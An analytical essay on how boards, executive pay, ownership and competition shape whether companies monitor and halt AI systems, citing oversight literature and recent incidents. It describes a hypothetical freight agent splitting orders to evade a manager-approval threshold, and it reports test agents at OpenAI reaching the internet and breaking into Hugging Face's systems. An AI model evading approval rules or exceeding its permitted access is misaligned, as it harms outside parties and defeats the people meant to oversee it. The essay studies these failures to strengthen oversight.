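# How corporate governance affects whether firms control their AI systems

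## What it means for a firm to control an AI system

Corporate governance is the arrangement of ownership, boards, pay, internal checks and law that determines who directs a company and in whose interest. Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems and deploy most of them, so corporate governance also affects whether anyone corrects or stops a system that misbehaves. Engineers can build ways to monitor an AI system, reverse its actions or shut it down. But people in the company must decide to use them, and doing so can cost money, delay a product or lose customers to a rival.

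Suppose a freight company licenses an AI agent, software that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, to book lorries from outside hauliers. Company rules require a manager to approve any booking above £10,000. In its third month, the agent starts splitting large jobs into orders of about £9,000 each, so no manager sees them. It also cancels orders late whenever a cheaper lorry turns up, which leaves small hauliers with empty vehicles. An analyst in the accounts department notices the pattern in a payment log. She can report it but has no right to suspend the agent. The head of purchasing does, but his bonus depends on haulage costs, which have fallen by a tenth since the agent arrived, and without it his staff would have to book by hand in the busiest month of the year. The board knows that costs have fallen but does not know about the split orders or late cancellations.

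A junior employee learns of the problem, but a manager two levels above her has the authority to stop the system. His department would pay for stopping it, while the hauliers pay if he leaves it running. The company has an off switch and a named person who is allowed to use it, but whether it controls the system depends on how control is defined.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners endorsed the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an act when the process that produced it responds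 to reasons and is their own. From this they derived two necessary conditions for control over a machine.

Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that it would have behaved differently had those reasons or facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The freight agent has a similar defect, because it responds to the figure in the approval rule but not to the rule's purpose, which is that a person should look at large commitments before the company makes them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing distinction between proximal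 reasons, which bear on a single action, and distal reasons, which are the plans, values and norms behind it. The agent's £9,000 orders each respect the proximal reason but together defeat the distal one.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and that same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No one has meaningful control in that situation, even though no one intends misuse. In the freight case, the vendor's engineers may know that such agents work around thresholds, and the head of purchasing knows that he answers for purchasing, but neither has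 both kinds of understanding.

An important limit of the account for companies is that a system can be under meaningful control and still serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly deploys a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war controls it, and is culpable for that reason. Likewise, a chief executive who fully understands the split orders and keeps them because they save money has not lost control of the agent.

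### Four tests for a firm

A company has meaningful control of an AI system when people in the firm have the information to understand what the system is doing, the authority and time to intervene, the capacity to change the outcome, and accountability for the result. These four practical tests draw on two papers. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns tracking and tracing into properties that designers can check. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates technical control, which is whether anyone can stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it.

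Overseers need more than a log file to be informed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements: signals must be available, overseers must notice them, and overseers must interpret them correctly. The freight company meets the first and partly meets the second, since one analyst noticed the signals. She may still be unable to tell whether they show a fault or a saving that somebody approved.

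A person has authority over the system if they may stop or change it, not just recommend doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person, rather than "the organisation", to hold this authority. They also want whoever challenges a decision to have pay and promotion that do not depend on its going ahead. The head of purchasing does not meet this second requirement.

A person can also have authority over an AI system without the ability to use it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a principle from earlier work on human–machine systems that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations has more authority than ability. Any assessment of control should therefore check separately whether the person has the time, skill and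 tools to act, and a workable alternative to the system.

AI agents make this third test hard. Baum and colleagues point out that if a person reviews every step, the company loses the autonomy it bought the agent for. A person who reviews only totals may not see the pattern until after the harm. They propose doing much of the human work before the agent starts. People write down the rules, the values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over to a person, then inspect the logs after it has run and revise the instructions. A limit on total daily spending per haulier would have caught the split orders, but somebody would have had to think of it, and the agent might in time have found its way around that limit too.

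Accountability is the fourth test. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish it from answerability, the duty to explain a decision, because accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction. They propose that firms record each consequential decision before acting on it, with the evidence, the objections and the name of the person who decided. Every agent would have a named owner, a one-line statement of purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. A separate system would keep the log, because an agent that writes its own log can falsify it. Reviewers would judge each decision on what people knew at the time, because managers would learn to avoid difficult cases if they were judged on outcomes alone.

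### Ability and willingness

Much of the literature on oversight treats motivation as part of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people along the chain who are capable of preventing unwanted outcomes and motivated to do so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. An overseer who meets the first three conditions but will not make the effort is ineffective.

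For the study of firms, it is more useful to treat ability and willingness separately. A firm's ability to control a system consists of the information, authority and means just described. Its willingness to intervene is its readiness to use them when it would lose money, speed or market position by doing so. Once the analyst's report reaches him, the head of purchasing is able but unwilling to intervene: he understands the problem and may suspend the agent, but prefers to wait until January. The analyst is willing but unable. The whole company could be in her position if the board ordered an immediate stop and then discovered that the company had dismissed the staff who used to book lorries by hand. The remedies also differ. Better monitoring would do little to make the head of purchasing act, and a different bonus would not enable the analyst to intervene. Willingness depends partly on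 how the firm's losses from stopping compare with the share of the damage that it would bear itself.

Real incidents are harder to classify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that the models were reaching the open internet, and that the company later conceded it could have responded sooner to early signals. The delay could look like unwillingness to act, but Rosenbacke and colleagues relate that engineers grasped the wider significance of the traffic only after an audit in July, which would make it a failure to interpret information.

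A second incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, suggests that control also depends on a firm's capacity to act on warnings. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, relays the company's account. Monitoring software flagged an agent about 15 minutes after it had reached an outside service, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. Staff stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, and OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of such a delay comes from unclear procedures and how much from reluctance to lose a training run.

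### Developers and deployers

A developer trains an AI model and decides whether and how to release it. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services, whether or not it built the system. The freight company is a deployer, its vendor may be a developer, and a firm such as OpenAI that runs its own agents internally is both.

Developers hold the earliest controls over an AI system. They choose what to train and when to stop training. They decide whether to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards, and they can later restrict a customer's access or withdraw the model. A halt is a decision to stop or delay training, release or operation. Developers lose some of these controls if they publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, because they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

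Deployers control the setting in which an AI system runs by deciding which accounts, files and budgets it may use, which outputs a person reviews, and when to switch it off. A person overrides the system by rejecting, changing or reversing a particular output or action. Gaube and colleagues describe these controls in a hospital that uses software to detect bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who sees a mistaken finding changes the report for that patient. If mistakes accumulate, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report to the vendor. The hospital cannot retrain the model, and the vendor does not see the individual patient, so each depends on the other for information.

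A deployer can also fail earlier, by not knowing which agents it runs. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved, and only one in five had a process for retiring them. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the researchers advise treating its figures as rough.

### Who decides inside a company

Shareholders own the company. They normally elect the directors and vote on a few major matters, such as mergers, but they do not run the business. The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets executive pay and approves major plans. Directors also owe the company legal duties, including a duty to oversee its central risks. Many boards include independent directors, who are not managers and have no other ties that would compromise their judgement of management. Executives decide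 what the company builds or buys, how fast, and how much to spend on checking it. Staff train, test and operate the systems and usually notice faults first, so most of the information about the systems is held by people with little authority.

Economists call this difficulty the principal–agent problem. An agent (here a person) acts for a principal, but knows things the principal cannot easily observe and may want things the principal does not. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that AI involves a chain of such relationships. The public depends on governments to protect it, and governments depend on what laboratories tell them. Inside a company the board depends on its executives, while the people who use an AI system depend on whoever developed it. In each relationship, the better-informed side may also have the stronger reason to proceed. An outside supervisor can help, but this adds another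 principal–agent relationship, since the supervisor may depend on the company for access and expertise.

Managers who serve shareholders faithfully do not necessarily make a company careful. The freight company's owners may gain from the split orders, because the hauliers bear part of the loss. In that case, a perfectly loyal manager leaves the agent running. The principal–agent problem explains why a board may fail to get the caution it wants, but it has little bearing on how much caution the board wants.

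Principal-agent theory applies only partly to AI systems. Baum and colleagues keep its tools of authorised actions, reports and constraints, but drop the assumption that the agent has interests which the principal can align through incentives. A bonus can change how a head of purchasing behaves, whereas an AI agent may have acquired dispositions in training that depart from its instructions. The AI agent also lacks the professional upbringing through which a new employee learns what a rule is for, so the company has to spell out each rule's purpose in advance.

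A company's legal form affects what its directors may take into account. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its founding certificate. Delaware, the US state where many large American companies register, offers this form. Anthropic adopted it in 2021, and OpenAI moved its business into such a corporation in 2025. A board that delays a profitable release on safety grounds can cite the public purpose to defend its decision. But directors still decide how to strike the balance, and the form alone doesn't change who elects them or give anyone outside the company a veto. Companies can also abandon the form. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May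 2024.

### What would count as evidence

A charter, a committee or a written right to stop a system shows that a power exists, but organisations often adopt respectable-looking structures and carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". Showing that governance changed a decision requires some idea of what the firm would have done otherwise, which three kinds of evidence can provide.

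The most direct evidence of control is a recorded veto, meaning a dated document that shows what management intended, who objected, with what authority, and what the company then did. A count of vetoes is much weaker evidence. Many vetoes may reflect vigilant supervisors or careless work earlier in the process, and few may mean that executives no longer bring forward proposals they expect to lose. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything. Using minor powers also does not prove that a body will use its strongest one. The Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and used much of it over several years, but never its most drastic measure, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

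Another kind of evidence is a comparison between firms that have similar products, size and competitive position but different governance. But founders choose their firms' governance structures. Cautious founders may set up a cautious board and would have withheld a risky model anyway, so a correlation between cautious boards and withheld models proves little about the effect of the board. Few companies work at the frontier of AI, and any two of them also differ in many ways besides governance.

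Comparing a firm's behaviour before and after a change in its structure avoids part of this difficulty. But companies tend to reform after an accident, a lawsuit or a change of chief executive, any of which could have changed their behaviour without the reform. The evidence that the reform made the difference is stronger if similar firms went through the same events, kept their old structure and behaved as before. Suppose the freight company's board gives its analyst the right to suspend the agent. If she then suspends it in December over the objections of the head of purchasing, and it stays off until someone has fixed it, the log entry is good evidence that the board's decision mattered.

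## Costs, competition and executive pay in the decision to intervene

When a firm stops an AI system, it immediately faces delayed sales or extra work. The benefit is a lower chance of a harm that might never have happened and that would have fallen partly on outsiders. A simple inequality with invented numbers illustrates this comparison, but real boards rarely have such precise figures.

### An illustrative calculation

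A firm that cares only about its own money intervenes when

r × s × L > B + K

On the left, r is how much the intervention reduces the probability of harm, and L is the total harm in money if it happens. The firm's share of harm, s, is the fraction the firm itself would bear through liability, lost customers or lost value. On the right, B is the profit the firm loses by intervening and K is the direct cost of the control, such as engineers' time.

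Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that makes payments for businesses. Another month of safety work would cut the probability of a serious failure by two percentage points (r = 2%). A failure would cost $5 billion in total, of which the developer would bear 20%. The developer would lose $60 million in profit from the delay and spend $5 million on the work.

The delay would reduce total expected harm by $100 million (2% of $5 billion). The developer would save only $20 million of that and the delay would cost it $65 million, so it releases the agent on schedule. Society as a whole would have been $35 million better off with the delay, even if the whole $65 million counts as a loss to society. Well-informed, loyal managers could still make this choice.

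The answer changes if one of the quantities changes enough:

| Case | Developer's expected saving | Developer's cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 million | $65 million | Release |
| Developer bears 70% of the harm | $70 million | $65 million | Delay |
| A test shows that r is 8% | $80 million | $65 million | Delay |
| Rival delays too, under an agreement both keep | $20 million | $15 million | Delay |

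Liability raises s, the share of the harm that the developer bears. In this example, the developer delays once s exceeds 65%, and the law on damages can move s towards that figure. But a developer worth $1 billion with no insurance can bear at most a fifth of a $5 billion loss, whatever a court orders, because it cannot pay more than it has.

Better information changes r, but a firm has too little reason to buy it. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the agent has a particular fault, and that a delay cuts the probability of failure by eight percentage points if the fault is present and by nothing if it is absent. The average reduction is two points, as in the starting case, so a developer that does not test goes ahead. If a test revealed the fault, the developer would delay, avoiding $80 million in expected losses at a cost of $65 million. The test is therefore worth $3.75 million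 to the developer, a quarter of the $15 million net gain. When everybody's losses are counted, a delay in that case avoids $400 million of expected harm for the same $65 million, so the test is worth about $84 million. The developer would therefore turn down a test that cost $10 million. It may even prefer not to test at all if a written record of a known fault would increase what it later has to pay in court.

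### Competition as a cost of stopping

Much of the cost of stopping comes from losing customers to rivals. Suppose $10 million of the developer's lost profit comes from making sales a month late, and the other $50 million from customers who sign with a competitor and never come back. If the competitor delays its agent for the same month, no customers move. Each developer then loses $10 million in profit and spends $5 million on safety work, but avoids $20 million in expected harm, so both come out $5 million ahead.

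Even if its competitor waits, the developer still has a reason to release. It would win the competitor's customers, worth $50 million, instead of the $5 million it would get by also waiting. If the competitor releases, a developer that waits ends up $45 million worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by releasing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both waited than if both released. An agreement to wait helps only if each firm can see whether the other is keeping it and would lose something by breaking it.

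Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said in an NPR interview (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*) that the leading developers are racing to build a technology they regard as inevitable. They all say they want to do it properly, but she questioned whether the public can trust a company with "a competitor breathing down their neck" to weigh the risks as the public would. Toner also said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI have volunteered to admit outside auditors. Auditors could in principle tell each firm whether its rivals were keeping an agreement, but she warned that auditors admitted voluntarily depend partly on the company's goodwill.

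Competitive pressure does not always prevent a firm from intervening. OpenAI's decision to delay its newest model and pause training, which prompted the interview, followed reports that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways. OpenAI may have accepted a competitive loss for the sake of safety, or it may have concluded that, after several public incidents, another would cost it more than before, which would be a rise in r or s. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement alone which explanation is right. Since February 2026, Anthropic has no longer committed to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

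### Where the calculation fails

The inequality requires a probability, r, that nobody can estimate reliably for new kinds of failure. With the other figures fixed, the developer should delay if r is above 6.5%, and society would want it to delay if r is above 1.3%. If the developer's engineers give estimates between 0.5% and 10%, the decision depends on whose estimate the company adopts. Managers who would lose a bonus if the company delayed have a reason to prefer a low estimate, and the paperwork would still look like an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

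The inequality also leaves out the value of waiting when harm may be irreversible. A developer can end a delay at any time but cannot recall a model whose weights others have downloaded, so waiting keeps both options open while the firm learns more. Another problem is that once a possible harm exceeds what a firm can lose, any further increase in the harm adds nothing to the firm's financial incentive to prevent it. If a developer has only $1 billion to lose and the possible harm rises from $5 billion to $50 billion, its share of the harm falls from 20% to 2%, and its expected saving from intervening stays at $20 million.

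Lost profit is also a poor measure of what society loses. In the example, $50 million of the $60 million goes to a competitor, so society loses only the remaining $10 million, the $5 million of safety work, and whatever customers lose by using a product they like less. The delay therefore looks even better for society if the competitor's agent is safer. If that agent is equally dangerous, customers who switch still face the same risk, and total harm falls by much less than $100 million.

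Finally, a firm's decisions are made by individuals. The person with the authority to stop a system, like the freight company's head of purchasing, also has his own pay to consider, which can make him more careless than the shareholders would like or, in principle, more careful.

### Why paying for adoption can weaken control

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examined what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. One example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not capture. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if teachers respond strongly to money and the tests are accurate.

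A case with two tasks shows how this works. A manager spends t₁ hours on adopting AI and t₂ hours on controlling it. The company pays a fixed salary β plus a bonus on the measured results of each task, x₁ and x₂:

w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Here α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates for adoption and control work. The measured result on each task equals the hours worked on it plus random error. The manager's cost of effort, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on total hours, so an hour of either task is equally tiring. If α₁ is larger than α₂, each hour moved from control to adoption raises expected pay by α₁ − α₂ without adding effort, so the manager spends every hour on adoption. The manager willingly does both only if the two rates are equal.

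If the company cannot measure control at all, α₂ is zero, and any bonus on adoption leads the manager to stop working on control. The best contract may then be a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a reward for results, so the manager still works, and without a bonus the manager has no reason to refuse the division of time that the company asks for.

A company might instead tie an equally strong bonus to a rough measure of control. But pay would then depend on luck, and a cautious employee would want compensation for that. In the model, this cost grows with the employee's dislike of risk and with the variance of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be on any other task that competes for the employee's attention.

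A company can easily measure AI adoption by counting licences, prompts, automated processes and savings. Control is harder to measure because it mostly prevents problems, and the obvious measures are ambiguous. A low number of overrides, for example, may mean that the system works well or that reviewers have stopped checking it. Under the theory, tying pay strongly to adoption should therefore reduce attention to control. The theory does not give the size of this effect, and its direction depends on the assumption that adoption and control compete for the same working hours. If the detailed logs that make an agent safer also make it easier to deploy, a bonus for adoption could improve control as well.

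Besides changing pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The freight company could keep the purchasing bonus and give the analyst, on a fixed salary, the authority to suspend the agent. This fails if the head of purchasing can overrule her, because his bonus would then influence whether the agent is suspended. The company could also restrict the competing activity, which Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to judge. For example, it could withhold bonuses on savings from an agent until the agent has passed an inspection. This would remove the reward for haste without requiring the company to measure how well people had controlled the agent.

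### How many executives have AI goals, and for what

Two counts of companies that included AI in executive incentive plans in 2026 appear to disagree. Danielle Kaye of Reuters reports in *Ralph Lauren lie la rémunération de ses dirigeants à l'intelligence artificielle* that about 12% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had AI-related goals in these plans, up from 5% in 2024. Her figures come from the Conference Board, a business research group, and the data firm ESGAUGE. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed the proxy statements, which listed companies send to shareholders before a vote, of about 2,500 companies. Its *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* (2026) reports that only 65 of them, or 2.6%, had brought AI into executive incentive plans.

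The choice of companies probably explains most of the gap. Twelve per cent of the S&P 500 is about 60 companies, close to the 65 that Pearl Meyer found in a sample five times the size of the index. If that sample includes most of the S&P 500, the two counts may cover largely the same companies, and AI goals may be very rare at smaller ones. Definitions also affect the counts. Haggerty explains in *AI in Incentive Plans* that Pearl Meyer counts formal measures, strategic objectives and assessments of an individual executive. An earlier version of his review found 58 companies, which is the source of the 2% figure that is also cited.

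Few of these goals are precise. About nine of Pearl Meyer's 65 companies (14%) used an explicit AI measure. Another 57% put AI inside a broader goal, such as a technology programme, and 29% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

Neither count separates goals that reward adoption from goals that reward control, so there is no reliable number for either, but the descriptions strongly suggest that adoption goals are more common. Haggerty concludes that most companies reward adoption, capability building and transformation. Three of his examples mention governance or risk (a life sciences company, a financial services company and one executive's personal goals), but all three combine it with training, use or deployment. Pearl Meyer lists governance and responsible use among the subjects of the broader and qualitative goals, but the explicit measures it describes concern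 adoption, utilisation, deployment or performance. On this evidence, a few companies give control some weight in executive pay, but goals that reward control alone are rare or absent.

Ralph Lauren is a clear example of a company that ties bonuses to AI adoption. For four years, the fashion company had adjusted annual bonuses partly according to a measure of citizenship and sustainability. Batish and Gordon report in *AI as a Performance Metric* that the company announced in its 2025 proxy statement that an AI scorecard would replace that measure and encourage executives' AI literacy and "enablement". According to Kaye, the company later reported strong results on its AI measures for the year to March 2026, which contributed to senior executives receiving the maximum bonus. Textron, an industrial company, also replaced an environmental and social measure with an AI one.

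Other companies have chosen goals closer to sales or cost. Batish and Gordon found that the chip maker Qorvo tied 20% of a long-term award to exploring and deploying AI tools that raise productivity. Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment, tied 10% of its annual plan to a goal of winning "the AI opportunity", which it linked to revenue growth. Recursion Pharmaceuticals tied about 16.7% to leading the use of data and AI in drug research. An executive could meet any of these goals without improving anyone's ability to override or stop an AI system.

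Pay rewards AI adoption more strongly than the small number of explicit AI goals suggests. Haggerty points out that revenue and profit measures may already capture the benefits of AI. If an agent cuts costs, the saving raises that year's profit and the executive's bonus. An avoided accident does not appear in the accounts, so a company with no AI goal can still reward executives heavily for adopting AI and very little for controlling it, as the freight company does.

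### Whether a control goal would work

A board could add a control goal to the executive bonus, but it would compete with much larger financial goals. Hodgson and Jones report in *What Companies Reward* that in S&P 500 companies using both kinds of measure, financial results typically carry about 70% of the annual bonus and nonfinancial ones about 30%. Boards rarely use nonfinancial measures in long-term awards. Suppose an executive can earn a $2 million bonus, with 70% based on financial results and 5% on control of AI systems. If halting a system cuts the financial part by a tenth, the executive loses $140,000, which is more than the $100,000 the control goal is worth, and so has a reason to leave the system running.

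Boards can also drop such goals quickly. *Human capital remains key feature in executive incentive plans despite ESG reframing* (2026), a study by the consultancy WTW, found that the share of S&P 500 companies with diversity measures in executive pay fell from 55% to 34% in a single year, after court rulings and changes in government policy. The share with at least one environmental, social or governance measure barely changed that year, at 76%. A control goal that a board adopts after a well-publicised accident could disappear just as fast once attention fades.

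Microsoft has come closer than most technology companies to paying executives for control of AI systems, though its scheme covers cybersecurity rather than AI. In 2024, after a US government review board criticised its security following an intrusion by hackers linked to China, the company tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. Its president, Brad Smith, told a committee of Congress that cybersecurity would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus. The rest of the bonus, including the part based on financial results, still depended on other measures. Microsoft also reorganised its security work in the same period, so a later improvement in security would not show that the bonus had caused it.

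Research on other nonfinancial goals gives some reason to think that executive pay can affect whether companies meet them. In *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria in executive compensation* (2019), Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor found that S&P 500 companies that tied executive pay to social and environmental criteria went on to reduce emissions and produce more green patents. But companies choose when to adopt such criteria, and a board that has just become interested in emissions may also cut them in other ways. Emissions and patents are also easier to measure than control over an AI system.

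In 2010, an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. Transocean still called 2010 its best year for safety and paid executives safety bonuses, because its formula used the rate and potential severity of incidents across the whole fleet. After public criticism, senior executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. A bonus based on the number of AI incidents could fail in the same way, because a company that avoided many small errors would score well despite one catastrophic failure. It would also give managers a reason to report fewer incidents.

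### Adoption targets for staff

Some companies also pay staff below executive level to use AI. According to an article on Mondaq, the law firm Shoosmiths offered to add £1 million to its bonus pool, subject to financial results, if its staff collectively entered one million prompts into Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Staff reached the target four months early, and the firm's next programme focused on AI skills and accreditation instead of usage.

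A target like this can help when people are reluctant to try a new tool, and the reward averaged only £1 a prompt, shared across the firm. But a careless prompt counts as much as a useful one, and lawyers get no credit for spending an hour checking an answer or deciding not to use the tool for a sensitive matter. The Mondaq article adds that law firms have since begun to question the cost of heavy use, including the use of expensive models for simple tasks. Haggerty warns that measuring executives on deployment can similarly reward them for rolling out tools that hardly anyone uses.

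Poor AI work often creates extra work for colleagues. Modern Retail's *Retailers are still figuring out how to tie AI goals* quotes a recruiter on growing concern about sub-standard AI output, and mentions a complaint by Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, that some employees use AI to produce more work that others then have to fix. A usage target rewards whoever produces the work, while the people who catch its errors fall behind on their own work and have less time to override the AI's output.

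### Tesla's 2025 award

Tesla's award to its chief executive, Elon Musk, is the largest example of pay that depends partly on deploying AI. Tesla sells driving software called Full Self-Driving and runs robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a driver. Shareholders approved the award in November 2025 by about 1.89 billion votes to 565 million, or 77% of the votes for or against, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). Reuters' *S&P 500 CEO pay jumps to record as Musk-inspired compensation plans spread* (2026) reports that Tesla valued the award at $158 billion. It could be worth up to $1 trillion if Musk meets every target.

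The award consists of about 424 million shares, roughly 12% of the company, in 12 equal parts. To earn each part, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to a set level and reach some of 12 operational milestones. According to the pay consultancy Meridian (2025), the first part requires a market value of $2 trillion and any one milestone, the second $2.5 trillion and any two, and so on. Four of the milestones concern products: 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to the driving software, one million robots delivered and one million robotaxis in commercial operation. The other eight are levels of profit before interest, tax and certain other costs. Musk could therefore earn the early parts without reaching the subscription or robotaxi milestone.

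None of the 12 milestones measures crashes, the reliability of the software or how often a person has to take over. Withdrawing robotaxis after a fault would reduce the number in commercial operation and might lower Tesla's market value, so a halt could set Musk back on both conditions. A fatal accident could do the same if customers cancelled subscriptions or regulators took the cars off the road. The award therefore gives Musk a reason to prevent harm that Tesla would bear through the reactions of customers, regulators and investors, but no added reason to protect people whose injuries would cost Tesla little.

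At the same meeting, a shareholder proposed that Tesla adopt targets and report on whether it could include sustainability measures in senior executives' pay. The proposal received about 9% of the votes cast for or against it. It did not concern the safety of driving software, so the vote does not show how shareholders would have voted on a safety milestone. The award may also affect other companies. Reuters quotes an official of the AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions, who said that boards now use Musk's pay as a reference for their own chief executives' pay.

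### Equity and the case for long holding

Founders and employees of AI developers often hold much of their wealth in their company's shares. They gain from fast growth but lose if an accident destroys the company's value, which is why many boards consider shares a better incentive than an annual bonus. The case is stronger if people must hold the shares for years, because a manager who can sell next month may ignore a harm that appears in three years. According to R&D World, the shares in Musk's Tesla award vest, or become fully his, only after 7.5 to 10 years. Tesla must also reach each market-value target on both a 30-day and a six-month average, so a brief jump in the share price does not earn him any shares.

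Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory gives this reply some support. In their model, an employee who owns the future returns from an asset may use it too cautiously or put too much effort into maintaining it, so the best contract also rewards output more strongly. For a part-owner of an AI company, the asset includes the company's reputation and its permission to operate. Long-held shares can therefore make an executive more careful than a salary and bonus would.

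Owning shares cannot make an executive more careful than the company's own finances justify. Suppose that delaying the developer's payments agent would save the company an expected $20 million and cost it $65 million. An executive with 1% of the shares would gain $200,000 and lose $650,000, so she would decide against the delay, as the company would. The delay would also avoid $80 million of harm to outsiders, but that does not affect her shares. If she also has a $1 million bonus for an on-time release, she will refuse any delay that benefits the company by less than $100 million. Holding her shares for longer makes her count losses that reach the company later, but not losses that fall only on outsiders.

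Awards with steep thresholds can also encourage gambling, even over a long period. Suppose Tesla would be worth $1.9 trillion if it withdrew a faulty robotaxi system, but would have an even chance of being worth $2.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion if it left the system running. The average for leaving it running is $1.8 trillion, so an ordinary shareholder would prefer withdrawal. An executive who earns the first part of the award at $2 trillion could reach that threshold only if the system kept running. Musk's large existing shareholding gives him a reason to prefer withdrawal, which an executive with an award but few other shares would lack.

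Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of the company's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. If a founder cares only about the money she keeps, such a pledge cuts her financial interest in a higher share price by four-fifths, so she has less to gain from a risky release. But the pledge does not reduce that interest if she values a dollar for her chosen charities as much as a dollar for herself. She may even feel more justified in pursuing growth, because a more valuable company would mean larger donations. The recipients would also gain from a higher share price, which could make them reluctant to criticise the company.

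A leader without shares can still have reasons to press ahead. Sam Altman received no stake when OpenAI restructured in 2025, but a chief executive can also be motivated by influence, reputation or the wish to finish first. Equity may matter more to employees, who have less influence over the company and for whom a share sale can be life-changing. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The crisis put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Loyalty, pressure from colleagues and anger at the board's failure to explain itself may have mattered as much as the money, but the board still faced a workforce with a large financial interest in reversing its decision.

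## Who appoints the directors: shareholders, founders, trusts and foundations

Whoever elects a company's directors has some influence over how it treats its AI systems. Most listed companies let shareholders choose them, with one vote per share. Several leading AI developers have instead given most of this power to founders with extra votes, to a trust that owns no equity, or to a charitable foundation.

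### From a board seat to a delayed release

Suppose an independent trust elects most of the directors at the developer of the payments agent. The release is ten days away, and the trustees would want a month's delay if they knew what the engineers know. They do not work at the company, so somebody has to tell them about the problem, and a majority of them must then agree that it is serious. They can press the directors they elected to delay the release, but directors owe their legal duties to the company and may refuse. The trustees can replace them if they can find people willing to serve who understand the agent well enough to judge it. The new directors have to call a meeting, get the test results from the executives and vote for the delay, and the chief executive has to carry it out. If the trustees had a direct right to halt the release, they would still have to learn of the problem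 and agree that it is serious, but they could then halt the release with a single written order.

A vote to remove a director can be quick. Delaware law lets the holders of enough votes do it in writing, without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids this. Finding replacements usually takes longer. In October 2025, the foundation that controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk disagreed with the board, and the chair and six other directors agreed to leave. Their successors took office 24 days later. That was quick for such a large company, but the payments agent would have been on sale for two weeks by then.

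Appointment rights are also weaker than a right to halt, because replacing directors is a drastic response to a disagreement over one product. It may frighten investors and lead other directors to resign, so trustees are likely to save it for a crisis. A narrow majority can also split. If a trust elects four of seven directors and the other three oppose a delay, a single trust appointee with doubts about the delay can defeat it.

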